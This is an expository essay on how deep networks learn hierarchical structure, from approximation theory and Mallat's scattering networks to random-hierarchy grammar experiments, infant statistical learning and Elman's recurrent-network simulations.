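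None of these theorems shows that gradient descent finds the good network. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) divides the total error into three parts: approximation error, because even the best network of a given size is imperfect; estimation error, because the number of examples is finite; and training error, because training may miss the network that fits the examples best. Petersen and Voigtlaender deal with the first part, and Imaizumi and Fukumizu with the first two. If training falls short of the best fit, the shortfall is added to Imaizumi and Fukumizu's bound.

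In practice, jumps still cause trouble where their exact shape matters. Neural operators are networks that map one whole function to another, such as a fluid's initial state to a later one. *Smooth Piecewise Cutting for Neural Operator to Handle Discontinuities and Sharp Transitions* (2026) reports that these networks turn jumps into steep but continuous transitions, which are hard to learn and can reduce accuracy in the smooth areas nearby. *Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions* (2026) proves that a deep network can capture the jump while a shallow one fits the smooth remainder to high accuracy. *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026) fixes the regions in advance and gives the network an extra input that depends on the region, so that the output can jump only at the known borders. Labelling a photograph requires much less precision,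 because the label only has to be right on either side of the border.

The number of dimensions is therefore a bigger obstacle than the jumps. At D = 40,000, all of these rates are too slow to guarantee anything useful. Petersen and Voigtlaender get around this by assuming that f(x) = g(τ(x)), where τ smoothly maps the many input coordinates to a few features and g is piecewise smooth. The exponent in the number of weights then depends only on the number of features, although the constant in front still depends on the number of inputs. For photographs, τ would have to discard the differences that don't affect the label.

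### What convolution and pooling discard

Mallat has worked out in detail how a convolutional network can discard such differences. He asks for a representation Φ(x) that shrinks the distance between pictures with the same label while keeping pictures with different labels at least a fixed distance apart.

Shifts are the simplest differences to discard. Because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere, shifting the picture shifts the layer's output by the same amount, and averaging the output over a window then removes most of the effect. But plain averaging also removes the detail. If a detector for fine stripes outputs +1, −1, +1, −1 as it moves across a striped shirt, the average is 0, the same as for a blank wall. If a rectifier first sets the negative outputs to 0, they become 1, 0, 1, 0, with an average of 1/2. When the shirt moves by one position, they become 0, 1, 0, 1, and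 the average is still 1/2. The result responds to the stripes but not to their exact position. Taking the largest value instead of the average would have the same effect.

Shifts alone do not reduce the problem much, since a picture can shift in only two directions. Small deformations, such as a slight slant in a handwritten 7, can vary in a huge number of ways, and a representation that ignores them discards far more. In *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011), he proved that a fixed network can do this. Its filters are wavelets, small wave patterns at several sizes and angles. If a deformation moves no point by more than s pixels and stretches the picture locally by at most a fraction t, then, leaving aside a term that Mallat neglects,

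‖Φ(deformed x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · m · (s/2^J + t) · ‖x‖

where 2^J is the width of the averaging window, m is the number of wavelet steps and C is a constant. With a window 32 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels contributes only 3/32 to the bracket. The Fourier transform, an older way of ignoring shifts, has no such protection against small stretches.

Sharp edges cause no difficulty because wavelet filters give values near zero on even surfaces and large values at a few places, mostly edges. An image therefore becomes a short list of strong responses.

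For handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier on top of these fixed filters matched the best error rates of the time. Photographs of objects need more than fixed filters, because ignoring shifts of every size loses patterns that matter for recognition. Mallat suggests that deeper, learned layers extend the same principle from shifts to rotations, and then to changes such as the differences between styles of chair. The feature for dog heads facing either way, in the network Olah's team studied, looks like an example. But Mallat's account of learned layers is a framework without guarantees, and he writes that a full understanding would still need approximation theorems and a proof that training converges.

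### Which steps survive for text

The first two steps of the argument from images hold, at least for convolutional networks. The third, that discontinuity does not prevent learning in stages, holds when thin borders separate large regions in which the answer varies smoothly. A string of letters has no such regions or borders, so the argument fails for text.

In one-hot coding, a string of ten letters is a point with 260 coordinates, ten of them 1 and the rest 0. There are 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, such points, and any two are at least √2 apart. If a coin toss decides whether each string gets the answer 0 or 1, two answers differ by at most 1, so this random table satisfies the smoothness assumption with L = 1/√2. The assumption therefore excludes no assignment of 0s and 1s, and a learner that relies on it alone has to see nearly every string.

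The number of letters in which two strings differ is a kind of distance, but it is a poor guide to the correct answer. The closest strings to "cat" include "cut", "cab" and "cqt", while "dog" is as far from it as a three-letter string can be.

Strings also lack thin borders. If a straight line crosses a square divided into 100 by 100 cells, it passes through at most 199 of the 10,000 cells, or about 2%. With 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the share is at most 0.2%. Sampling an image more finely therefore makes the trouble at the border negligible, but a string can't be sampled more finely. If the task is to tell whether a string contains an odd number of vowels, replacing one letter with another changes the answer for 105 of the 325 possible pairs of letters, or about a third, whatever the length of the string.

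The guarantees also do not cover the strings. They bound an error averaged over the whole cube, and the strings take up no volume in it, so a network could be wrong on every string and still meet the bound.

Jumps in the output are even easier to represent in text than in images. If c₁ is 1 when the first letter is "c", and u₂ and t₃ work the same way for the second and third letters, then a single unit, relu(c₁ + u₂ + t₃ − 2), gives 1 for "cut" and 0 for every other three-letter string. No input falls on the ramp between 0 and 1. But using one unit per string amounts to a lookup table, which learns nothing about strings it has not seen. Convolution carries over to text, because a detector for "ing" is useful anywhere in it. Stability under small deformations does not, because a word can't be slightly stretched, and averaging over positions makes "act" look the same as "cat".

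### Can learned vectors supply the nearness?

Symbols have no built-in nearness, but the vectors a network learns for them can supply it. If training places similar symbols close together, the network has far fewer cases to learn. Suppose the answer for a ten-letter string depends only on which places hold vowels. Once the vowels are close together and the consonants are too, the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible strings reduce to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and an example with "b" in third place also shows what happens with "d" or "k" there. Petersen and Voigtlaender describe this solution, with the learned vectors serving as the map τ.

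But their theorem assumes that a suitable τ exists and does not show how to find it. Their condition that τ be smooth also doesn't help with strings, for the same reason that a random table of answers counts as smooth. Much of the nearness in photographs is there before training starts, but for symbols it has to come from the data, which is possible only if the data have certain properties.

First, symbols have to recur for the network to learn useful vectors for them. Training adjusts a symbol's vector mainly when the symbol appears, so a word that occurs once in the training text keeps a vector close to its random starting point. The 26 letters of the English alphabet recur constantly, while whole sentences almost never do.

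For a network to learn from text, symbols that behave alike must also appear in similar contexts. Replacing each letter with a fixed code, as with the coloured beads, preserves this pattern. But if each letter were replaced using a fresh random code at every position, as in a perfect cipher, every letter would follow every other equally often. Training to predict the next symbol would then not push any two symbols' vectors closer together than any others, and the network could learn nothing from the text, however long it was.

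Finally, the similarity has to be relevant to the answer. "a" and "u" share a role in spelling, but the network has to keep them apart to distinguish "cat" from "cut". This is again Mallat's requirement that a network group inputs that belong together without merging those it must distinguish. Vectors with many coordinates can meet this requirement by being close in some directions and far apart in others, and units in higher layers can change their output sharply wherever a small difference matters.

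Even with good vectors for letters, a network still has most of its learning to do. In spelling, "cat" is close to "cut" and far from "dog", but in a sentence "cat" and "dog" are nearly interchangeable. To use that, the network has to combine letters into a feature for the whole word, then learn from the surrounding text which other words it resembles. Phrases pose the same problem, because every level in a hierarchy of symbols needs its own measure of similarity, which the level below does not provide.

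## Can a deep network learn a hierarchy made only of symbols?

It is hard to test in English whether a network can find these similarities level by level, because nobody has a complete list of the rules that a perfect learner would find. Researchers therefore make artificial languages, in which they know every rule and can count how many examples a network needs. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) designed one such language, the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, and a lot of later work builds on it.

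### From a label to a string

The model is a simple context-free grammar, a set of rules that rewrite one symbol as a string of symbols, so each sentence has a tree structure. A program starts from a label, such as the name of a category, and replaces it with s symbols. It then replaces each of those with s symbols from the next level's alphabet, and so on for L rounds, which gives a string of d = s^L symbols. Every symbol has m interchangeable spellings, called synonyms, and the program picks one at random each time. No two symbols share a spelling, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the string to the label.

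Suppose a small grammar expands each symbol into a pair (s = 2) in each of two rounds. In the first round, the label A can become PQ or RP, and the label B can become QQ or PR. In the second, P can become xy or zx, Q can become yy or xz, and R can become zz or yx. The string xyyy is P followed by Q, so its label is A. Replacing xy with its synonym zx changes two letters but not the label. Replacing only the first x with y gives yyyy, which is Q followed by Q, so the label becomes B.

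The Random Hierarchy Model draws its rules at random once and then keeps them fixed. The network gets strings and their labels but never P, Q or R, and it has to predict the labels of strings outside its training set.

A larger case has ten labels, ten symbols at every level, ten spellings for each symbol and three rounds of pairs (n_c = v = m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3 in the model's notation). Its strings are eight symbols long. The first round spells a label in 10 ways, the second spells the resulting two symbols in 10² ways, and the third spells the resulting four in 10⁴ ways. That makes 10⁷ strings per label and 100 million in all. An alphabet of ten has exactly that many eight-symbol strings, so every string has a label.

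Similar inputs often have different labels in this grammar. Changing one symbol turns its pair into one of the 99 other pairs, only 9 of which have the same parent. With random rules, the parent therefore changes 10 times in 11. When it does, the same odds apply at each of the next two levels, so about three-quarters of one-symbol changes, (10/11)³, alter the label.

### Ten thousand examples out of a hundred million

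Cagnetta and colleagues measured the sample complexity of this task, which is the number of training examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy. They trained convolutional networks with one layer more than the grammar has levels, and set the target at a tenth of the error of random guessing. The number of examples came out close to

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

whatever the size of the alphabet. In the ten-symbol case this is 10 × 10³ = 10,000 examples, or one string in every 10,000. Deep fully connected networks, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring symbols, gave similar results. One more level would double the length of the strings and multiply their number by 100 million, but the network would need only ten times as many examples.

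Two-layer networks did much worse. The team tested them on four-symbol strings with an easier target, an error 70% as high as that of random guessing. The number of examples they needed was proportional to the number of possible strings, which is the curse of dimensionality again. If the proportion holds for longer strings, a two-layer network would need a sizeable share of the 100 million possible strings in the ten-symbol case.

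The team also tried the formula on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But these values of L and m are guesses, because nobody has counted the synonyms of real visual features such as wheels. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model describes photographs.

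### Merging symbols by counting

The labels carry information about the hidden symbols. Since xy and zx both spell the symbol P, the program's choice between them doesn't affect anything above them in the tree. Strings that begin with xy therefore have the same mix of labels as strings that begin with zx. Strings that begin with a pair spelling a different symbol will usually have a different mix.

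In the ten-symbol case, there are ten options at each of three levels, so 1,000 sequences of choices lead from a label down to a given place in the string. They end in 100 possible pairs, so on average ten of them lead to any one pair. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √10, or 3. One pair may have a probability of 13 in 1,000 under some label, and another pair 7 in 1,000. Pairs that are synonyms always have the same probability.

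A finite training set gives only noisy estimates of these frequencies. Out of P examples, about P/1,000 have a given label and a given pair in a given place. With P = 10,000 that is ten examples, and chance again moves the number by about √10. This noise hides the differences between pairs when there is much less data, but they become clear with much more. For any grammar, the noise equals the variation between pairs when P = n_c · m^L, which is the number of examples at which the deep networks began to succeed.

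Gradient descent can pick up these counts. Cagnetta and colleagues worked through a single training step for a small network that receives only the first pair of each string and has a separate weight for every possible pair. All these weights start at 1. In unit h, the weight for the pair μ changes in proportion to

Σ_α a_{h,α} · ( N(μ, α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c · P) )

where N(μ, α) is the number of training strings with pair μ and label α, N(μ) is the total for that pair, and the a's are fixed random output weights. Two pairs with the same counts get the same change, so after one step the unit responds to synonyms alike. The next layer can then treat the string as four hidden symbols instead of eight letters, and merge those in turn. The later merges are easier, because hidden symbols are closer to the label in the tree and correlate with it more strongly.

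To check whether trained networks do merge synonyms, the team compared two distances in a layer's activity f:

S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here x′ is the string x with all its groups at one level replaced by random synonyms, and y is an unrelated string. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer's activity as much as replacing the whole string, and a value near 0 means that swapping synonyms barely changes it. In convolutional networks, S fell towards 0 at about n_c · m^L examples. The second layer became insensitive to swaps of lowest-level synonyms, and the third layer became insensitive to swaps one level up. The first layer could not do this because a single linear transformation cannot in general give all the synonyms of a symbol the same output.

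This measure shows what a layer ignores, which pictures of single units do not. The networks passed the test on symbols with no built-in nearness.

A suitable architecture is not enough. In very wide networks with a certain scaling of the weights, training can fit the examples while moving each weight only slightly, a condition called the lazy regime. The network then behaves much like a kernel method, using the features it had at its random starting point. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in this regime with connections that matched the grammar's tree. These networks still suffered from the curse of dimensionality, because they could not merge the synonyms without changing their features.

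Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars from about m^L examples, apart from smaller factors. They train one layer at a time from the bottom. Each layer uses ordinary regression to predict the label from the first group of symbols at its level, so its output approximates the mix of labels that occur with that group. A fixed random transformation then pushes groups with different label mixes apart before the next layer is trained. The proof has to show that errors don't grow too large from layer to layer.

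Their theorem requires that every group occur often enough, and that any two groups that are not synonyms differ enough in the mix of labels they appear with. Normal training changes all layers at once, but the theorem covers a simpler procedure, and the network's design includes the group size s. The claim that shallow networks must need exponentially many examples still rests on experiments and a heuristic argument.

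### When no part gives a hint

Merging by counting depends on differences between label mixes, and some hierarchies have no such differences. In one example, 0 becomes 00 or 11, and 1 becomes 01 or 10. After three rounds, the label is 1 if the eight-symbol string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This is the parity problem, an extended version of exclusive-or. Its tree has the same shape as before, but half of the strings that begin with 01 have the label 1 and half have the label 0, and the same holds for 00, 10 and 11. Even seven of the eight symbols give no information about the label, so a learner that counts has no basis for choosing its first merge.

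Cagnetta and colleagues built larger grammars of this kind by choosing the rules so that every pair occurs equally often under every label. Convolutional networks of the right depth performed close to random guessing on them, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible strings. The failure was clearest when the alphabet had more than two symbols.

Gradient descent fails to learn the rule from strings and their labels alone, even though the examples contain enough information to determine it and a deep network could represent it. Someone who suspects a parity rule can find it by solving linear equations, using about as many examples as the string has symbols. Ren and colleagues point out that the task is also easy for a learner that receives the hidden symbols, because it can read off the rules directly.

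Rules in which changing one symbol can change the label are therefore learnable in some cases and practically unlearnable in others. In the random ten-symbol grammar, three-quarters of one-symbol changes alter the label, and networks learn the grammar from one string in 10,000. In parity, every such change alters the label, but the more important difference is that no part of the string gives any information about the label by itself. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but it probably also appears more often in complaints than in praise, so counting it would help a network tell them apart.

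### Blanks between the symbols

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) connected the symbol model with photographs by adding blanks. A line drawing of a dog still shows a dog if the lines move a little, because only a few lines define it. In this version of the grammar, each meaningful symbol sits at a random place in a small cell with s₀ blanks, and a blank produces only blanks at the levels below. If each symbol produces a pair, with three levels and one blank per meaningful symbol, a string has 64 positions, eight of which hold meaningful symbols. Those eight can move slightly without changing the label, which is a discrete counterpart of the small deformations that Mallat analysed.

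A shifted copy of a pair comes from the same hidden symbol as the original, so it has the same correlation with the label, just as a synonym does. Tomasini and Wyart found that networks needed the same number of training examples to learn to ignore shifts as to learn to ignore synonyms. That may explain an older finding that networks make fewer errors on CIFAR-10 when they are less sensitive to smooth deformations of an image, and that this sensitivity falls as the training set grows. On this account, lower sensitivity and lower error both result from finding the hierarchy, and neither causes the other.

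The blanks cost data. For convolutional networks the number of examples grows like

(s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^L

and for locally connected networks, which have the same small patches but separate weights at every position, the first factor is (s₀ + 1)^L. With one blank per symbol and three levels, these factors are 4 and 8.

Photographs have both a hierarchy and tolerance for small shifts, so success on images doesn't show which of the two makes learning possible. Artificial grammars can have the hierarchy without the tolerance. Networks learned the hierarchy both with and without blanks, so tolerance for shifts is not required.

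### When nobody marks the boundaries

In all these grammars every symbol has the same number of children, so the parts always fall in the same places. Positions 1 and 2 form a pair, and positions 3 and 4 form the next. Sentences in natural language are less regular. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars in which each symbol can become either two or three symbols. With three levels, a sentence has between 8 and 27 symbols, and the number of tree shapes that fit a sentence of typical length grows exponentially with that length.

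The same stretch of symbols can have more than one reading. If P can become xy and Q can become xyz, then xyz may be a Q, or a P followed by the start of something else. English readers face the same ambiguity in sentences that begin "The complex houses", where "houses" may turn out to be the verb. The learner has to find the rules and the boundaries together, since it needs each to find the other.

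Parley and colleagues give an algorithm that does this from sentences and their labels:

1. For every pair of neighbouring symbols, measure how its presence anywhere in a sentence correlates with each label.
2. Keep the pairs with strong correlations, and group those with the same pattern across labels. Each group contains the two-symbol spellings of one hidden symbol.
3. Measure the correlations of triples too, and subtract what each triple inherits from the pairs inside it. Assign the triples that still correlate to the group whose pattern they match.
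4. Mark every stretch of the sentence that the rules allow as a spelling of some hidden symbol. Then repeat the procedure one level up, with hidden symbols in place of letters.

Some of the marks in the last step are wrong. If the grammar uses a fraction f of all possible pairs and triples, a stretch that is not a unit still fits some rule with probability about f. The team proves that for a very large alphabet these false marks have a negligible effect on the correlations, so the algorithm can continue up the hierarchy.

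They predict that the number of examples needed grows like

P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol becomes a pair, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol spellings per symbol. The triples at the bottom level are the bottleneck, because there are many more of them than pairs and each is rarer. Their strongest connection to the label runs through pairs at all the higher levels, and the remaining factors measure how weak that connection is. With three levels, and a quarter of all pairs and triples in use, the formula grows like v⁵. Doubling the alphabet then takes 32 times as many examples.

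Convolutional networks followed the prediction. The learning curves for different alphabet sizes coincided once the team divided the number of examples by the predicted number. This held in the v⁵ case and in a sparser grammar where the formula gives v². On grammars so ambiguous that even a perfect parser cannot always tell the label, the networks' loss levelled off at the lowest value any method could reach.

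Transformers followed the same formula on sparse grammars with two and three levels, as did a network built with branching connections that mirror the steps of a parser. With three levels, the branching network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the convolutional network needed a number in between. In these tests, the architecture changed the constant in front of the formula but not the growth rate.

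The task is still much easier than learning English from text, because every sentence comes with a label and every branch of the tree has the same depth. In English a noun phrase can contain another noun phrase, as "the cat that the dog chased" does, so a rule can apply to its own output and branches end at different depths. The proofs cover only the algorithm. Networks trained by gradient descent are conjectured to do something similar, and this conjecture predicted the learning curves well.

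### Learning without labels

Most of the text that language models learn from is unlabeled. In next-symbol prediction, the next symbol takes the place of the label, and the network can use only correlations among the symbols. The ten-symbol grammar produces no such correlations, because every eight-symbol string is valid and equally likely. A text made of these strings is random noise, and no network could predict its next symbol with better than one-in-ten accuracy. The grammar still has a hierarchy, but only the labels reveal it. A network can learn a grammar from unlabeled text only if the grammar rules some strings out.

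*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies grammars whose hierarchy is made only of symbols. In one grammar, each level has 32 symbols, and each symbol can be written in 8 ways as a pair of symbols from the level below. Three levels produce strings of eight symbols, and only 67 million of about a trillion possible strings are valid. The network reads the first seven symbols of a string and predicts the eighth.

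Symbols that are close together in the tree correlate more strongly than symbols that are far apart. Suppose that the nearest common ancestor of two symbols is ℓ levels up. There are v choices for the ancestor, m for its spelling, and then m² for each level below, since both branches have a choice. The correlation stands out from the noise when the number of examples exceeds about

P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

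The predicted training set sizes for the three levels of this grammar are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. A program that counts whole strings would have to collect all 67 million. The loss of trained transformers fell in steps, at roughly the predicted sizes, as they became able to use the neighbouring symbol, then three symbols back, then seven.

The team also tested what the layers of convolutional networks represent when trained on a four-level grammar. They either replaced a hidden symbol in the input or kept the symbol and drew a new spelling for it. Around the predicted number of training examples, the higher layers stopped responding to a new spelling but still responded to a new symbol. The networks had learned, without any labels, to represent hidden symbols that never appear in their data. Measurements of correlations in Shakespeare's plays and in Wikipedia suggest that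 real text limits networks in a similar way.

Architecture matters more here than it did with labels. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found loss curves suggesting that transformers need about v · m^(2ℓ+1) examples to infer the hidden symbols up to level ℓ, while convolutional networks need about v · m^(ℓ+2). For a grammar with 16 symbols and 4 spellings each, the predicted numbers at the third hidden level are about 350,000 and 22,000, respectively.

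They propose weight sharing as the explanation. A convolutional network that has learned a spelling rule near the end of the string, where correlations with the last symbol are strongest, applies it everywhere in the string. It can then correlate the last symbol with distant hidden symbols instead of distant letters. To test this, the team trained locally connected networks, which lack shared weights. These learned as quickly as the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then slowed down much as the transformers did.

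But these transformers consisted only of attention layers, and they had to predict only the last symbol. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) trained transformers to fill in symbols hidden at random places in the string. Those transformers needed about v · m^(L+1) examples to learn the whole hierarchy, the same growth rate as for the convolutional networks. At least part of the earlier transformers' disadvantage may therefore have come from the last-symbol task.

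Their main finding is that a network needs fewer examples if it predicts its own representation of a hidden part of the string instead of predicting letters. When it predicts letters, the signal that reveals a high-level symbol must pass down the whole tree, and each rule weakens it. When it predicts its own representation, the target rises through the hierarchy as learning goes on, so each new level is as easy to learn as the first and about v · m³ examples are enough at any depth. They proved this for a clustering algorithm and also tested data2vec, an existing method in which one network predicts the activity of a slowly updated copy of itself. With four levels, the number of examples grew like m to the power 2.8, where predicting letters would give a power of 5. They don't know whether real text would show the same reduction, and they propose a direct comparison with next-token prediction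 as a first test.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, also learn the low-level rules first. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that after training on a moderate amount of data, they produced output that was consistent within short stretches but incoherent as a whole. It estimates that they need about m^(L+1) examples to learn all the rules.

### Longer and more ambiguous strings

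Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether a standard transformer can learn a grammar that is hard to parse, and what it represents once it has. They trained models with the 12-layer design of the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3 up to 729 symbols long. Each rule produces two or three symbols, and in the hardest grammars each hidden level has only three symbols, so almost any short stretch fits several trees. They note that even a person who already had the tree might need scratch paper and half an hour to check one string.

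Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the better models usually completed it without breaking any rules. Memorising strings cannot explain this, because the hardest grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ of them. Versions whose attention depends on the distance between symbols did better on the harder grammars than the original design, which gives each position its own learned vector.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict the hidden symbol above each position, at each level of the tree. The table gives the probes' percent accuracy on the hardest grammar. The first model is a GPT-2 with rotary positions, one of the distance-based methods. DeBERTa is a transformer trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides.

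| Hidden level | GPT-2 with rotary positions | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Second | 97.7 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| Third | 95.2 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| Fourth | 93.3 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Fifth | 94.2 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The untrained model matters because this probe combines activity from the whole string and can work out a good deal even without training. DeBERTa does worse at the higher levels of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest this is because a model can usually fill in a blank from the 20 or so symbols around it, so training does little to make it represent those levels.

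They also argue that the GPT models follow something like the textbook parsing method, dynamic programming. It fills in a table of which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the string, building long stretches by joining adjacent shorter ones. In the trained models, the activity at the last symbol of a part was enough to identify the hidden symbol above it. After subtracting the general preference for nearby positions, they found that attention from there still went mostly to the last symbols of neighbouring parts. This kind of parser would need exactly those connections, but they did not show that the models depend on them, so their claim remains a good guess.

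Another experiment replaced each digit with a bag of many different tokens, from which the program drew one at random each time. The models learned these grammars too, and each token's learned vector encoded which bag it came from. Training to predict the next symbol had thus produced similarities between tokens that the symbols themselves lacked.

English grammar was easy by comparison. A GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters learned to good accuracy a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English sentences. Strings from this grammar average 28 tokens, and their parts are far less ambiguous. But the symbols were already grammatical categories, such as "adverb" and "adjective", so the model did not have to learn which words behave alike.

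The digit strings have no spaces or punctuation to show where one part ends and the next begins, but the probes could read those boundaries from the trained GPT models almost perfectly, at every level of the tree.

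## Can a recurrent network find words in an unbroken stream of letters?

The digit strings in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had no spaces, yet trained transformers still represented where the parts ended. Speech poses a similar problem because it has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant learning a language has to work out where the words are. A network that reads text without spaces faces much the same problem. Since 1990, researchers have used this task to test whether networks can find a level of language that isn't marked in their input.

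### Predictability as a cue

Inside a word, each syllable limits what can come next, whereas many different words can follow a finished one. The next sound is therefore harder to predict at a word boundary. The usual measure is the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

P(Y after X) = (number of times XY occurs) / (number of times X occurs)

Take a made-up language with three words, "pabi", "tudo" and "gola", and this stream of speech:

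pabitudogolapabigolatudopabi

"Pa" occurs three times and "bi" follows it every time, so the transitional probability from "pa" to "bi" is 3/3 = 1. The probability is also 1 from "tu" to "do" and from "go" to "la". "Tu" follows "bi" once and "go" follows it once (the last "bi" ends the stream), so each of those transitions has a probability of 1/2, as do all the other transitions between words. A listener who cuts the stream wherever the probability drops recovers the three words without knowing any of them beforehand.

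Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can use this cue. They joined four nonsense words of three syllables each, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order, with no word twice in a row. A speech synthesiser read the sequence in a monotone for two minutes without pauses or stress. The transitional probability was 1 within words. Between words it was 1/3, because any of the other three words could come next.

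Infants can't report what they have learned, so the team measured how long they listened. A loudspeaker repeated one three-syllable string for as long as the infant kept looking towards a blinking light. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to strings of the same syllables in orders they had never heard. Infants who know a sound well tend to listen longer to something new, so the difference suggests that they recognised the words. The second experiment was harder because it compared the words with "part-words", the last syllable of one word followed by the first two of another, which the infants had also heard in the stream. A new group of 24 still listened longer to the part-words, for an average of 7.60 seconds against 6.77 for the words.

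These differences are small but statistically significant. A more serious problem with the design is that each word occurred 45 times in the two minutes and each part-word only about 15 times, so the infants may just have remembered the strings they had heard most often. *Structured Sequence Learning*, a review, points out this ambiguity and describes a follow-up by the same researchers, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*. It controlled for how often the syllables occurred together, and infants still used the transitional probabilities.

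In the three decades since, researchers have found the same kind of learning with tones, shapes and visual scenes. In *Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025), two of the original team describe how this learning could build a hierarchy. A beginner tracks sequences of syllables and, after learning some words, can also track sequences of words. They see an open problem in the unlimited number of statistics that any stream contains, and suggest that what learners already know narrows the search.

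### Elman's letter stream

Bates and Elman's commentary on the 1996 study summarized its message as "babies can learn". Elman (1990) had already found the same cue in *Finding Structure in Time*, by training a small recurrent network of the simplest kind to predict the next letter. Nothing about words was built into the network.

Elman first made an artificial sequence by putting the consonants b, d and g in random order, then replacing every b with "ba", every d with "dii" and every g with "guuu". After training, the network's prediction error was high at the consonants, which were random, and low at the vowels. The network had also learned how many vowels to expect. Each letter was coded as six features, one of which marked consonants, and the network predicted that feature well even when it could not predict which consonant would come. Transitional probabilities between neighbouring letters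 aren't enough to predict when the next consonant will come. In "guuu", another "u" follows each of the first two and a consonant follows the third, so the network has to keep track of how far into the group it is.

For the main test, a program made 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words and ran them together into 4,963 letters with no breaks. Each letter had a random five-digit code of 0s and 1s, so the codes contained no information about which letters were alike. A network with 20 hidden units read the stream ten times.

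The stream included text such as "manyyearsagoaboyandgirllivedbythesea". The prediction error was high at the start of each word and fell as more of the word arrived. Elman read this as an imperfect cue to where words begin. For example, the "y" in "they" looks like the start of a new word because it follows "the". Two words that often occur together could also look like one, a mistake that young children make with set phrases.

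Elman's experiment showed that the sequence of letters contains usable information about word boundaries and that a simple network can extract it. The test was easy, since each of the 15 words occurred about 85 times on average. Elman found the boundaries in a graph of the network's errors, so the result did not show that the network had a feature for them. He did not offer the experiment as a model of how children learn words. He wrote that prediction isn't a language learner's main goal and that children can also use the situation and the meaning.

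### Word classes from word order

Elman's best-known simulation took whole words as input, one level above letters. He sorted 29 nouns and verbs into classes such as humans, food and verbs of destruction, and a program filled simple templates with them to make 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Each word had a one-hot code, so the code for "cat" was no more similar to the code for "dog" than to the code for "smash". He trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word, using six passes through all 27,354 words.

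Elman's network could not predict the exact next word, because several were always possible. Elman therefore compared the network's output with the actual frequencies of the words that could follow. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means identical proportions.

He then averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the words by similarity. This produced a tree of categories that the network had not been given, with verbs on one branch and nouns on the other. Verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do. Nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

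The cognitive scientist Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such groups even in an untrained network. The hidden activity depends on the preceding words, and nouns and verbs follow different words. Elman responded by grouping the individual occurrences of each word instead of the averages. No occurrence of a word ended up on another word's branch, and the larger groups stayed the same. This answers part of the objection, but running the same analysis on an untrained network would have answered it more directly.

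Elman also tested the trained network on a word it had never seen. He replaced "man" with "zog" throughout a new set of sentences and did no further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had occupied. Training had never adjusted the weights for "zog", so its position must have come from the surrounding words and what the network had learned about which kinds of words to expect in which places.

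Elman's tree is a hierarchy of categories, in which a dragon is a large animal, an animal and a noun, whereas finding words in a stream of letters requires a hierarchy of parts, in which letters make up words and words make up phrases. Elman's two main simulations each dealt with one level, and neither network had to learn word classes from letters.

### Larger networks that read letters

In the 2010s, researchers trained much bigger recurrent networks on real text, one character at a time, but they left the spaces in. In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton trained one with about 4.9 million weights on Wikipedia for five days, using eight graphics processors. Its predictions allowed each character to be encoded in an average of 1.55 bits.

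In *Training and analysing deep recurrent neural networks*, Michiel Hermans and Benjamin Schrauwen tested whether stacking layers helps by training three networks of about the same size on 1.4 billion characters of Wikipedia. The one-layer network scored 1.610 bits per character. The two five-layer networks scored 1.557 when every layer contributed directly to the output and 1.541 when only the top layer did.

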